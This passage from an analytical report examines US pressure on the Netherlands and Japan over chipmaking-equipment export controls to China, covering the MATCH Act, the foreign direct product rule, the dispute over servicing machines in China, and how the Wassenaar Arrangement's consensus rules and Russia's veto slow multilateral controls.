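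Japan has another reason for caution. On 29 June 2026 China banned exports of dual-use items to 20 Japanese organisations and put 20 more on a watch list, according to Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026). The Chinese government cited Japanese rearmament and did not mention chip controls. Even so, the measure shows how easily China could restrict supplies to Japanese equipment makers if Japan tightened its chip controls further.

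The Dutch government has continued to cooperate with the United States in other ways. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the declaration in Washington in the same week that the Dutch government was lobbying against a bill to restrict ASML's sales (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

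That bill, the MATCH Act, would push allies to align their equipment controls with the American ones. Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He warned that the bill could end ASML's business in China. ASML expects around 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China.

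## American pressure on allied suppliers and the MATCH Act

The Dutch and Japanese governments adopted their controls under their own laws, but since October 2023 the United States has also claimed the power to license some of their companies' exports. The MATCH Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in April 2026, would give allies a deadline to match American controls and would extend US licensing to their companies if they missed it. Congress had not passed the bill by 8 December 2026, and the Dutch government was trying to stop it.

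### How US law can reach a foreign machine

Unlike the de minimis rule, which could not stop the EUV sale, the foreign direct product rule does not depend on the American share of a machine's parts. For an etching tool that Tokyo Electron builds in Japan for a Chinese fab, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The tool contains chips.
2. The makers of those chips almost certainly used American design software or American chipmaking equipment, so the chips are "direct products" of US technology.
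3. A tool that contains such a chip falls under US export rules if the rule covers that type of tool and the destination or buyer.
4. Tokyo Electron then needs a US licence, unless Japan has an exemption.

The same steps apply to an ASML immersion machine. The second step is hard to dispute because few fabs work without American tools. The MATCH Act would make it even harder to dispute by treating the chips as "presumptively" made with US technology, so the exporter would probably have to show otherwise.

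A company that ignored the rule would risk fines, asset seizure and the loss of American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, which draws partly on conversations with people in government and the chip industry.

The December 2024 rule exempts the Netherlands and Japan, so for them it stops at the fourth step. The exemption helps a company even when its own government and the United States both control the same machine. ASML can apply for a license from the Dutch government, which promises to judge each case on its merits, rather than from American officials, who apply a presumption of denial to China's advanced fabs.

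The Netherlands and Japan received the exemption before they had listed the new tools. It therefore gave both governments something to lose if they did not follow the United States, rather than rewarding them for controls already in place.

The coordination was more voluntary in some rounds than in others. In January 2023 the United States had no general claim over Dutch or Japanese machines, so the allies could have refused despite diplomatic pressure. The Dutch government could only decide who would issue the licences for the older immersion machines, because ASML already needed an American licence to supply an advanced Chinese fab. In 2025 the Dutch and Japanese governments could legally have left the new tools off their lists, but the United States could then have withdrawn the exemption.

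ChinaTalk argues that the Dutch and Japanese governments have implicitly accepted the American claim in one respect, by letting the United States use the rule to stop banned tools from being smuggled through other countries. Accepting that exports from their own countries need American licences would be a much larger concession.

### What the MATCH Act would require

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). It covers equipment that China and other "countries of concern" do not make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The list must include at least:

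- all immersion DUV machines
- cobalt deposition tools
- cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures
- deposition and etching tools for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections used to stack chips
- everything that already needs a US licence for any buyer in China

The MATCH Act covers the tools it names "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". This would remove the 2.40 nm overlay limit in the Dutch and Japanese controls, so immersion machines of any age would be covered. An amendment has since dropped the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

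Two kinds of restriction would apply. The first would cover the listed tools throughout China, except at existing fabs that foreign companies own and run, so ASML could not sell an immersion machine even to a Chinese fab that makes only 28 nm chips. The second would cover almost any product for certain facilities, including all Chinese-owned advanced fabs, all facilities of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and the factories of Chinese equipment makers. Under this restriction, ASML could not sell SMIC a dry DUV machine either.

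The original timetable starts on the day the bill becomes law. American officials begin talks with the allies immediately and send Congress a list of tools and facilities within 60 days. On day 150, they must either certify that every allied supplier country has implemented equivalent controls or name those that have not. Announcing or publishing controls would not be enough. The Commerce Department must then apply US controls to the named countries' equipment, either directly or by restricting what their companies may do with essential American components.

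An ally could later get the American controls lifted by adopting its own. If the ally then weakened its controls, the United States would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days of establishing that the ally had done so.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) followed on 13 April with the same 150-day period. It calls a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" the best way to align the controls, but does not say what those incentives would be. Before the United States could act against an ally, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm national security.

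### How the House softened its bill

On 22 April the House foreign affairs committee approved, with further changes, a milder text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The vote was 36 to 8, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page, *MATCH Act*. On 16 June Baumgartner proposed adding much the same terms to the annual defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

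| | Original House and Senate bills | House texts of 20 April and 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools and facilities due | Day 60 | Day 90 |
| Deadline for allies | Day 150 | Day 240 |
| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Allied licences to supply the listed facilities | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at those facilities | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence required |

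The change on servicing may be smaller than it looks. The operative clauses of the June text require a licence for servicing but do not direct officials to refuse it. However, the text also requires an annual certification that officials review servicing applications "under the same standard", directly after a clause that sets a presumption of denial for exports. This could mean that servicing gets the same presumption, or that American and allied officials must apply the same standard as each other. ASML's business in China could depend on which reading the Commerce Department adopts.

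Other changes give the administration more leverage. The April and June texts list "removing existing license exemptions" for allied countries among the ways to extend US control, which would put the December 2024 exemption at risk. Under both texts, lenient licensing could also count as weakening an ally's controls, so a government could not satisfy the law by listing a machine and then routinely approving its export.

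Attaching the MATCH Act to the defence bill improved its chances, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. The House approved its version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*. The Senate's version had failed to advance eight days earlier, with 46 votes against and only 50 of the 60 it needed in favour, according to the opinion article *Chuck Schumer Torpedoes NDAA* (Borrajero, 2026). Schumer led the opposition to the defence bill, but he is also a sponsor of the MATCH Act.

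Three conservative groups, including Heritage Action, later urged the House leadership to keep the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips in the final defence legislation. Semafor, which obtained their letter, reported that the White House opposed the bills.

The Dutch technology news site IO+ published the most recent report, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, on 8 December 2026. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said the MATCH Act was too broad and might be left out of the defence bill unless Congress could amend it in time, but he still expected enough support for further limits on China's access to chip technology. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December for talks on the bill.

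### The case for the bill

The sponsors mainly argue that allied controls are weaker than American ones, so the United States bears costs without the full benefit. The gaps that Kevin Wolf described to the Senate in 2023 still largely exist, and the bill addresses all of them. It restricts servicing by Dutch and Japanese companies, names the most important Chinese chipmakers, and covers supplies to Chinese equipment makers.

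They also object to controls that depend on the buyer's identity. Senator Pete Ricketts, who introduced the Senate bill, called the current system a patchwork that China easily bypasses with front companies (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*). If the controls covered all of China, a front company would gain nothing by hiding its links to SMIC. This argument is strong for immersion machines, which very few companies can supply, but weaker for tools that Chinese companies can nearly match.

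Fairness to American companies is another concern. Ricketts said the present arrangement "puts American companies last", because Lam Research must stay out of fabs where Tokyo Electron can still work. ChinaTalk says servicing in China provides up to 25% of an allied company's income. The share appears to be far lower for ASML, whose total sales to China in 2023 exceeded its machine sales there by only about €0.8 billion, or 3% of its revenue. That difference includes upgrades as well as servicing.

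Supporters also think the allies have had enough time. The United States has repeatedly adopted stricter controls first and waited for the others, and ChinaTalk reports that many in Washington consider the allies slow. Judging by the dates alone, that complaint was fair for the first two rounds but less so for the third. The servicing gap is better evidence for the supporters' view, because it has existed since October 2022 and three rounds of allied controls have not closed it.

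The MATCH Act might reassure allies who saw the Trump administration trade away its controls on chip design software in 2025, because it would prevent a president from doing the same with the equipment controls. ChinaTalk describes the controls under the Act as nearly permanent, but the House versions of the bill would expire after five years.

### The servicing dispute

Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, so ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate the machines, replace worn parts and do preventive work. The original House bill defines servicing broadly enough to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and advice on adjusting the process.

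Servicing matters more now because China has already bought many machines. CXMT and YMTC have enough DUV machines in stock for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A ban on new sales would have little effect on the two companies during that time, while a ban on servicing would affect the machines they already have.

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to service tools in China's advanced fabs. ChinaTalk says the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service tools there, even machines they can no longer sell. This slightly oversimplifies the Dutch position, because ASML has needed a Dutch licence since September 2024 to supply spare parts and software updates for its older immersion machines. The Dutch government can therefore cut off much of the servicing, but has chosen to use that power case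 by case.

The foreign direct product rule covers some kinds of servicing better than others. The usual steps apply to a spare part or a software update, because an exporter ships it, but a Dutch engineer who adjusts a machine in Shanghai may not be exporting anything. The April and June texts therefore also refer to General Prohibition 10, an American rule that forbids anyone to service goods that they know were involved in an export violation. The Commerce Department could "clarify" that rule to cover more maintenance, though this would stretch the rule if the original sale had been legal.

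Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think all the machines would stop working within a year without servicing. IO+ forecasts a milder effect, with yields (the share of usable chips) deteriorating within 12–18 months.

Some evidence weighs against the more dramatic forecast. American companies had to withdraw from the advanced fabs in October 2022, yet those fabs were still making chips for Huawei years later. The comparison is imperfect because some American servicing may have continued under licence, and Chinese companies can replace etching and deposition tools more easily than lithography machines. Still, it suggests that a fab can keep running for more than a year without support from some of its suppliers.

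China would have several ways to cope with a ban. Most of the engineers who maintain ASML and Tokyo Electron machines in China are Chinese, and many work for local subcontractors. ChinaTalk expects them to keep doing the work, probably for more money. They would still lack help from the specialists ASML sends from abroad, and probably new software.

Parts would be harder to replace. For example, an immersion machine uses up its laser light source, which usually comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. In ChinaTalk's reading, the bill leaves unclear whether these suppliers could still deliver lasers to a fab that ASML may not service. Under the April and June texts, officials must consider whether light sources and lasers belong on the list of restricted equipment, so the answer would depend on that review. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might supply a substitute,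 and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many parts.

A servicing ban would therefore probably reduce China's chip output gradually, and would affect lithography much more than other steps in chipmaking. According to ChinaTalk, advanced chipmaking in China could end for some years if the ASML machines became unusable.

There seems to be no reliable public count of the machines. IO+ says that over 300 ASML systems operate in China, but this is too low to include every ASML machine there. ASML sold about €15 billion worth of machines to China in 2023 and 2024 combined. Even if each had cost €80–90 million, as its advanced immersion models do, that would be 170–190 machines. Many were older types that cost much less, so the real number must be higher, and ASML had already been selling to China for years. The figure of 300 may cover only immersion machines, or only those in certain fabs.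 Counts can also differ on whether they include Nikon and Canon machines, second-hand ones, and machines still in storage. A servicing ban's reach depends on how many machines are running in the listed facilities, which is harder to find out than how many ASML has shipped.

### Objections from Europe, and the risks for Japan

The Dutch government objects most to the claim that another country could decide what Dutch companies export. After talks in Washington in June, Sjoerdsma said that export control "simply works best when countries cooperate out of conviction", according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The government prefers case-by-case licensing and fears that the bill would speed up China's development of its own machines. In late November the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable"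 and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026).

The European Commission takes a similar view. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in early December that allies must agree on export restrictions through consultation, not impose them unilaterally. Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, Dutch and German members of the European Parliament, argue that selective enforcement could damage European trust in American technology policy. Critics point out that Nvidia still sells some advanced AI chips to China, while the bill would stop ASML from selling machines that are a generation old.

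ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%. Based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the lost revenue would be €4.6–4.9 billion. Given the 2023 figures, servicing in China alone is unlikely to bring in that much, so the estimate probably includes lost sales of machines that Chinese customers would no longer buy if ASML could not maintain them.

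IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that a ban on both selling and servicing would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. ASML earned €27 billion in China over the past three years, an average of €9 billion a year, so a $9 billion loss would mean losing most of its business there.

Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would also be affected. Tokyo Electron may have more to fear from Chinese competitors than ASML does, because China's etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require. A Chinese fab that lost Tokyo Electron's support might switch permanently to a domestic supplier. China has also recently imposed restrictions on Japanese companies. Both are reasons for the Japanese government to prefer narrow controls that it can adjust itself.

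China had protested against the Dutch controls well before the bill, and analysts think it might retaliate against European industry if the bill passes. China also has "blocking rules" against complying with foreign laws that its government considers unjustified, so ASML might break Chinese law if it stopped servicing a machine because of an American order.

ChinaTalk suggests that China might retaliate less against the United States if Congress imposed the controls, because the president could say that the decision was not the administration's. Allied governments could try to blame Washington in the same way. This might help them somewhat, but they would also be admitting that they no longer controlled their own exports.

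### Would a deadline make the allies faster?

The deadlines are demanding compared with the allies' past response times. Only the Dutch response to the December 2024 update, which took 120 days, would have met a 150-day deadline. Under a 240-day deadline, the Netherlands and Japan would both have been on time in the latest round but late in the first two.

Japan would have the most trouble with the original timetable. METI has needed 114 to 135 days to bring a draft rule into force. If it waited for the American list on day 60, it would have 90 days left. The House's later timetable leaves 150 days after the list, which would give METI between two and five weeks to write its draft. METI could also start earlier on immersion machines, which are certain to be on the list, or shorten its consultation.

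A public deadline also lets Chinese customers know how long they have to buy. The bill requires officials who want to extend the deadline to explain what they have done to prevent stockpiling, but it contains no equivalent requirement for the first 150 or 240 days. With the longer deadline and the full extension, Chinese companies could have 300 days to buy after the bill became law, in addition to the months Congress spent debating it.

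The evidence that pressure makes allies act sooner is mixed. American licensing of the older immersion machines reduced the harm from the Dutch delay after October 2023 but did not shorten it. The allies acted much faster after December 2024, when they had exemptions to protect, but they had also done more of the work in advance.

The MATCH Act has not yet produced faster controls. By 8 December, 250 days had passed since Baumgartner introduced it, longer than the 240 days the later House texts would allow, and neither ally appears to have added chipmaking equipment to its list in that time. This is a poor test of what an enacted law would do, because the allies have good reason to wait. The White House opposes the bill, Congress keeps changing it, and an ally that acted early might concede something the final law did not require.

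Even after enactment, the threat would depend on an administration willing to carry it out. ChinaTalk expects the current administration to enforce no more than the minimum. If the Dutch government expected that too, a deadline would do little to make it act faster.

Such a threat has gone wrong before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. It had hardly consulted the allies, who told their companies to carry on, and it withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk notes that American officials, by contrast, have been negotiating over chip equipment for years. It also notes that European governments saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, whereas the equipment controls mainly threaten the sales of particular companies. ASML also relies on American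 technology, which would make it harder for the Dutch government to order the company to ignore US law.

So far the dispute has not ended other cooperation, as the Dutch decision to join Pax Silica in June shows. But Dutch ministers have spent a good deal of time on it, travelling repeatedly to Washington to argue about who decides on export controls when they could have been negotiating over which machines to control.

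The United States would still need allied help to enforce any controls it imposed. Dutch officials can inspect shipments and company records in the Netherlands much more easily than American officials can. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick accused ASML of circumventing the restrictions and said one of its most sophisticated machines had reached China. ASML denied this. Sjoerdsma said the two governments already worked closely to stop such diversion, and that coercion would make voluntary cooperation very difficult.

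## How the Wassenaar Arrangement decides and how long it takes

The Dutch cabinet would have preferred to control immersion machines through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia, a member, has blocked several additions to the control lists since 2022, but this route would have been slower even without a Russian veto. The arrangement normally takes nine or ten months to decide on a proposal, and members have then usually needed at least another six months to put the decision into law.

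### CoCom, the Cold War committee

The arrangement replaced CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies had agreed since 1950 on what not to sell to communist countries. British and French officials led the first CoCom negotiations. American officials wanted this because they thought it would make other European governments more likely to join. CoCom never had more than 17 members, according to Casey, and no member was an adversary of another.

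Each CoCom member could veto any change to the control lists, as Wassenaar members still can, and could also veto another member's sale of certain highly controlled goods. If a Dutch company wanted to sell such goods to Poland, the Dutch government had to ask the other members for an exception, and any of them could refuse. The United States asked for the most exceptions and also vetoed the most requests, which annoyed its allies. Under CoCom's "no-undercut" rule, if one member had refused a sale, another could not license the same product for the same country.

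The committee worked in secret. The United States revealed its existence in 1953, but the members never published their lists, so scholars had to reconstruct them by comparing national lists. Secrecy let European governments take part without having to defend their participation at home or risk Soviet retaliation. The Dutch and Japanese governments kept quiet in January 2023 for much the same reasons.

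Even this small group of allies often disagreed. American officials at many points wanted a total embargo, while the Europeans, who had more trade to lose, wanted to restrict only goods with clear military uses. By the mid-1950s the Europeans had persuaded CoCom to lift some controls. American negotiators sometimes bypassed the committee. From 1984, for instance, they coordinated supercomputer controls with Japan, and later with Canada.

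### A successor that includes Russia

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many US allies saw CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. On 16 November 1993 the 17 members agreed to replace it. CoCom ended on 31 March 1994, before its successor existed, so the members kept CoCom's lists in force through their own laws.

Russia joined the talks in September 1995. The first plenary, in April 1996, broke off because the members could not agree on everything. The 33 founding states reached final consensus on 12 July 1996, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015). The talks took 969 days, more than eight times as long as the American, Dutch and Japanese talks after October 2022, though founding a permanent body is a much bigger task than agreeing on controls for one set of machines.

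The arrangement now has 42 members, 26 of them in the European Union. India was the last to join, in 2017. China applied in the 2000s, but its application stalled, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Existing members worried about China's record on weapons proliferation, and China gradually lost interest.

Members make political commitments rather than legal ones. They agree on a munitions list and a list of more than 1,000 dual-use items, and each then controls those items under its own law. Each state has "sole responsibility" for deciding whether to approve an export, so no member can veto another's sale. If the United States refuses a licence for a sensitive item and Japan approves an essentially identical sale within three years, Japan only has to notify the other members within 60 days. Casey describes this as a duty to consult before approving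 the sale, but the founding document requires only notice afterwards.

Adding immersion machines to the list would have politically committed members to require an export licence for them. Each government could still have granted licences, so the listing alone would not have stopped ASML's sales to China. But if a government wants to block sales, a licence requirement can be enough, as happened with EUV machines.

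### A proposal's first year

The plenary, in which all members are represented, normally meets once a year, in December. It takes every decision by consensus, as the arrangement's secretariat explains in the WTO's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Before the plenary meets, an Experts Group works through the proposed changes to the control lists.

Members keep their discussions confidential, but leaked cables from the American delegation show the schedule for 2008. The United States submitted proposals in February, and the experts met in the spring and again from 15 to 26 September. Ten American proposals were still open after the spring meeting, and the delegation won agreement on eight of them in September, according to WikiLeaks' *Cable 08UNVIEVIENNA559* (2008). The plenary met on 2 and 3 December, so a proposal submitted in February waited 278 to 306 days for a decision, even if the experts had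 accepted it in the spring.

A proposal that the experts cannot settle by the autumn usually has to wait for the next year's plenary. In September 2008 they were still working on encryption and satellite navigation receivers, and asked the plenary to let them continue in 2009. Smaller groups refined proposals between the main meetings, and 13 of the 40 members at the time attended at least some of these talks from 15 to 25 June 2009, according to WikiLeaks' *Cable 09UNVIEVIENNA337* (2009). The plenary agreed changes in both areas on 3 December 2009 (NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by a US security nonprofit), 433 days after the September 2008 meeting ended.

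The annual schedule also makes the process easy to disrupt. Every meeting in 2020 was cancelled because of the pandemic, and the 2019 lists stayed in force. Members agreed on new changes in 2021.

### From the decision to national law

Publication is quick. The 2025 plenary ended on 4 December, and the new lists appeared the next day, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025). But they do not bind exporters until governments change their own rules, which takes much longer:

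| Members' decision | Entry into force | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2012 | United States, 20 June 2013 | 190 |
| 23 December 2021 | United States, 24 February 2023 | 428 |
| 5 December 2024 | European Union, 15 November 2025 | 345 |

The changes of December 2012 are a good example of the Arrangement's normal speed. Members tightened controls on spacecraft and relaxed some on machine tools, among other changes. The United States implemented the dual-use list changes through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013), which took effect on the day of publication. If members submitted the proposals in February 2012, in line with the 2008 calendar, the process from proposal to US rule took 477 to 505 days, or about 16 months.

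Later American rules took longer. The 428 days in the table are for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), although the United States may have implemented some of the 2021 changes earlier. The bureau published its *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) 321 days after the 2022 plenary.

EU countries rely on a common list, which the European Commission updates. After the December 2024 plenary, the Commission issued the new version on 8 September 2025. The European Parliament then had two months to object, and the list took effect a week after that period ended, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List*.

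A government may also reconsider a control after members have agreed to it. In December 2013 the plenary agreed on controls for internet surveillance systems and related tools. The United States did not propose a rule until 20 May 2015, 532 days later, and in March 2016 it concluded that members needed to renegotiate the control. Neither Russia nor the consensus rule caused this delay, since the members had already agreed.

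### What Russia has blocked since 2022

The arrangement has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022, according to SIPRI. There is no public record of who objected to what, so the details come from officials and researchers. Russia reportedly blocked American proposals on quantum technologies (Brockmann and Héau, *The multilateral export control regimes*). European Parliament researchers described additions to the EU's own list in September 2025 as technologies that Russia had blocked. They include equipment for making and testing semiconductors, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). This suggests that the veto the Dutch government expected in 2023 did happen.

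Wassenaar members still agreed on some new controls after the full-scale war in Ukraine began. In December 2022 they adopted controls on supersonic flight technology and on a type of motor for submarines, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). In 2023 they added equipment for producing certain electronic components. William Reinsch, a former US export control official, therefore overstated the problem when he argued in CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* that Russia's membership had made consensus on anything "virtually impossible".

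The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) lists more new controls, on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making the metal powders used in high-performance 3D printing. Members also clarified an entry on coated substrates for semiconductor manufacturing, so Russia has not blocked every change related to chips.

The changes have still been fairly modest. The European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes that Wassenaar and similar bodies made in 2024. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no new controls, only updates to entries such as lasers and cameras, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater viewing systems. Russia seems to accept technical maintenance and some new entries, but to block several of the new entries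 that matter most to the United States and Europe.

The arrangement has otherwise worked better than some similar bodies. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, which also include Russia, could not agree on a public statement after their 2022 and 2023 plenaries. Wassenaar issued one in both years and kept appointing new chairs. A Dutch official has chaired its Experts Group since January 2025, but this does not allow the Netherlands to overrule Russia.

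### Why the others cannot remove Russia

The arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member. Because members decide by consensus, Russia could presumably block them from creating one. Reinsch also expected some other members to oppose expulsion, so the body might lose three or four members instead of one if it tried.

American and European officials discussed the problem in January 2024. They considered excluding Russia or continuing without it, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one", according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). Russia was still a member in December 2025.

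Willing members could also leave, keep the current lists in their national laws and found a new body, much as the CoCom states did in 1994. They would not need Russia's consent, but they would lose a forum that still updates most of the list. The change from CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement took 969 days.

The United States has become less involved. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back staff contacts with foreign governments, according to SIPRI. If so, the United States, as well as Russia, is making agreement harder.

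South Korea took over the chair for 2026. The next plenary was due in Vienna that December, on the arrangement's 30th anniversary, but no public reports of its outcome appear to have come out by 8 December.

### Comparison with the three governments

The Russian veto makes the comparison too easy, because any agreement is faster than none. A better test is to ask how long Wassenaar would have needed if nobody had objected. Suppose the United States had submitted its October 2022 controls in February 2023, in time for that year's plenary on 30 November:

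| Route | Agreement | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Three governments | Day 112 | Day 289 (Japan), day 329 (Netherlands) |
| Wassenaar without objections (hypothetical) | Day 419 | Day 609, at the American speed of 2013 |

The smaller group was faster than Wassenaar would have been even at its normal speed. If every Wassenaar member had changed its law on the day of the plenary, the controls would still have started 90 days later than the Dutch order and 130 days later than the Japanese ordinance.

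If the United States had submitted the controls in February 2022, the plenary could have approved them on 1 December, only 55 days after the American rule. But the United States would have had to show its plans to 41 other governments, including Russia's, eight months before acting. Chinese companies might then have heard about the plans and started buying earlier.

Wassenaar decisions also apply to 42 states rather than three, and the EU and some non-members base their own control lists on them. This helps governments that lack the legal power or political support to control an item on their own. The other members would have added less than usual for immersion machines, since only Dutch and Japanese companies make them. But those members could still have helped stop the resale of used machines from fabs in countries such as Germany and South Korea.

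Some of the preparation for faster controls also took place in Wassenaar. SIPRI finds that members discussed quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing there before governments and the EU adopted their own controls on these technologies. The Dutch and Japanese lithography controls reuse the Wassenaar formula for feature size, with a different constant. Officials therefore had earlier work to build on, though it is hard to say how much time this saved.

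### Size, consensus or a hostile member?

A simple model shows how the three causes are connected. If each of *n* members independently accepts a proposal with probability *p*, the chance of consensus is

$$P = p^n$$

If each member independently has a 98% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance of consensus is 94% for three members, 71% for CoCom's 17 and 43% for Wassenaar's 42. A single member that always refuses reduces it to zero. Real governments bargain and persuade one another, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly small risks of refusal add up.

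The consensus rule alone cannot explain the difference in speed, because the American, Dutch and Japanese governments also needed unanimity. Any of them could have refused. All four of the main export control regimes work by consensus, so there is no similar body with majority voting to compare them with.

The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on goods for chemical and biological weapons, shows that a large group can keep agreeing on new controls. It has 43 participants, not including Russia, and decides by consensus. In June 2023 it agreed to add another chemical to its list of weapons precursors. However, few governments want to defend sales of such chemicals, whereas chipmaking equipment earns billions, so the comparison does not prove that Wassenaar's 41 members other than Russia would have agreed to control immersion lithography machines.

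Only about a third of the members took part in the technical talks of June 2009, which also suggests that the number of members matters less than it seems. Many states probably have little at stake in a given entry and accept what the others work out.

There is better evidence for the effect of a hostile member. The rules and the 42 members stayed the same after February 2022, but Russia's relations with most of the others changed, and several major proposals then failed. But the proposals themselves may also have become more difficult. Brockmann and Héau point out that members had already discussed key emerging technologies for several years without agreeing, and that technology can change faster than members can update the list.

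The annual meeting schedule is a fourth cause, and it accounts for much of the ordinary delay. A proposal that misses one December plenary waits for the next, regardless of the number of members or Russia's position. More frequent plenaries would shorten this wait without changing the membership or the consensus rule, but national implementation would still take months.

The available evidence can therefore distinguish the effects of Russia's veto and the annual calendar from those of the other causes, but it can't separate the effect of the group's size from that of its consensus rule. It also can't show how many other members would have opposed controls aimed at China. According to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), Reinsch told a hearing during the Clinton administration that for Wassenaar's most advanced industrial economies "China is an important market, not a threat". Some members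 wanted China to join. Governments that still hold these views have had little need to say so since 2022, because they could expect Russia to object for them.

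## Parallel national controls and the European Union's own list

When Russia blocked new controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, governments that wanted them wrote much the same controls into their own laws. By December 2024, 14 countries had controls on quantum computers that the United States treated as equivalent to its own. The European Union added quantum computers, immersion lithography machines and other items to its common list in November 2025, almost three years after the first Wassenaar plenary since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

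### The American rule of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) took effect on 6 September 2024. It covers quantum computers and their components, some chipmaking equipment, technology for gate-all-around transistors, and metal 3D printing equipment. The bureau wrote that the controls came out of "extensive discussions with international partners". Some of those partners, including Japan, had published their rules first.

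Exporters need a licence to send these items to any country. Officials presume approval for a group of trusted countries and denial for China and other countries of concern, and judge other applications case by case. Companies had 60 days to prepare for the licence requirement on quantum items bound for trusted countries.

A licence exception lifts the licence requirement for exports to countries that control the same items with equivalent technical limits. For example, an American company can send a quantum computer to Germany without applying for a licence, because Germany also controls exports of such machines. In late November 2024 the same shipment to South Korea needed a licence, because South Korea had no matching control yet. Presumably American officials worried that a buyer there could resell the computer to China.

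The exception works item by item. For quantum computers, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) gives these dates:

| Eligible from | Countries |
|---|---|
| 6 September 2024 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, United Kingdom |
| 17 September 2024 | Denmark, Finland, Japan |
| 1 November 2024 | Norway |
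| 2 December 2024 | Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovenia |

Only Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom qualified for every item in the rule. Germany, France and Japan qualified for quantum computers and gate-all-around technology, but not for 3D-printing equipment.

The table gives the date on which the United States recognised each country's controls. All 14 countries qualified within 87 days, but they adopted their controls over a longer period, since the seven that qualified on the first day must have adopted theirs earlier. The Netherlands qualified on 2 December, the day after its order took effect, even though its government had already worked closely with the United States on chipmaking equipment. The United States therefore does not seem to have recognised close partners' controls before they took effect.

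The exception is a fairly weak incentive for a trusted country, because officials would probably approve its licences anyway. Qualifying mainly saves its companies paperwork and waiting time. Asia Business Daily reported that South Korea's exclusion might put its companies at a disadvantage, but that the presumption of approval would limit the effect.

### How the EU got round the veto

France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden adopted national lists for emerging technologies. These could differ in wording, legal form and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The European Commission worried that differing national rules would let companies export from whichever member state had the weakest ones, WorldECR reported. A used immersion machine, for example, needed no licence under the Dutch order to move from the Netherlands to another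 EU country. If that country had no matching control, the new owner might have been able to sell the machine to China.

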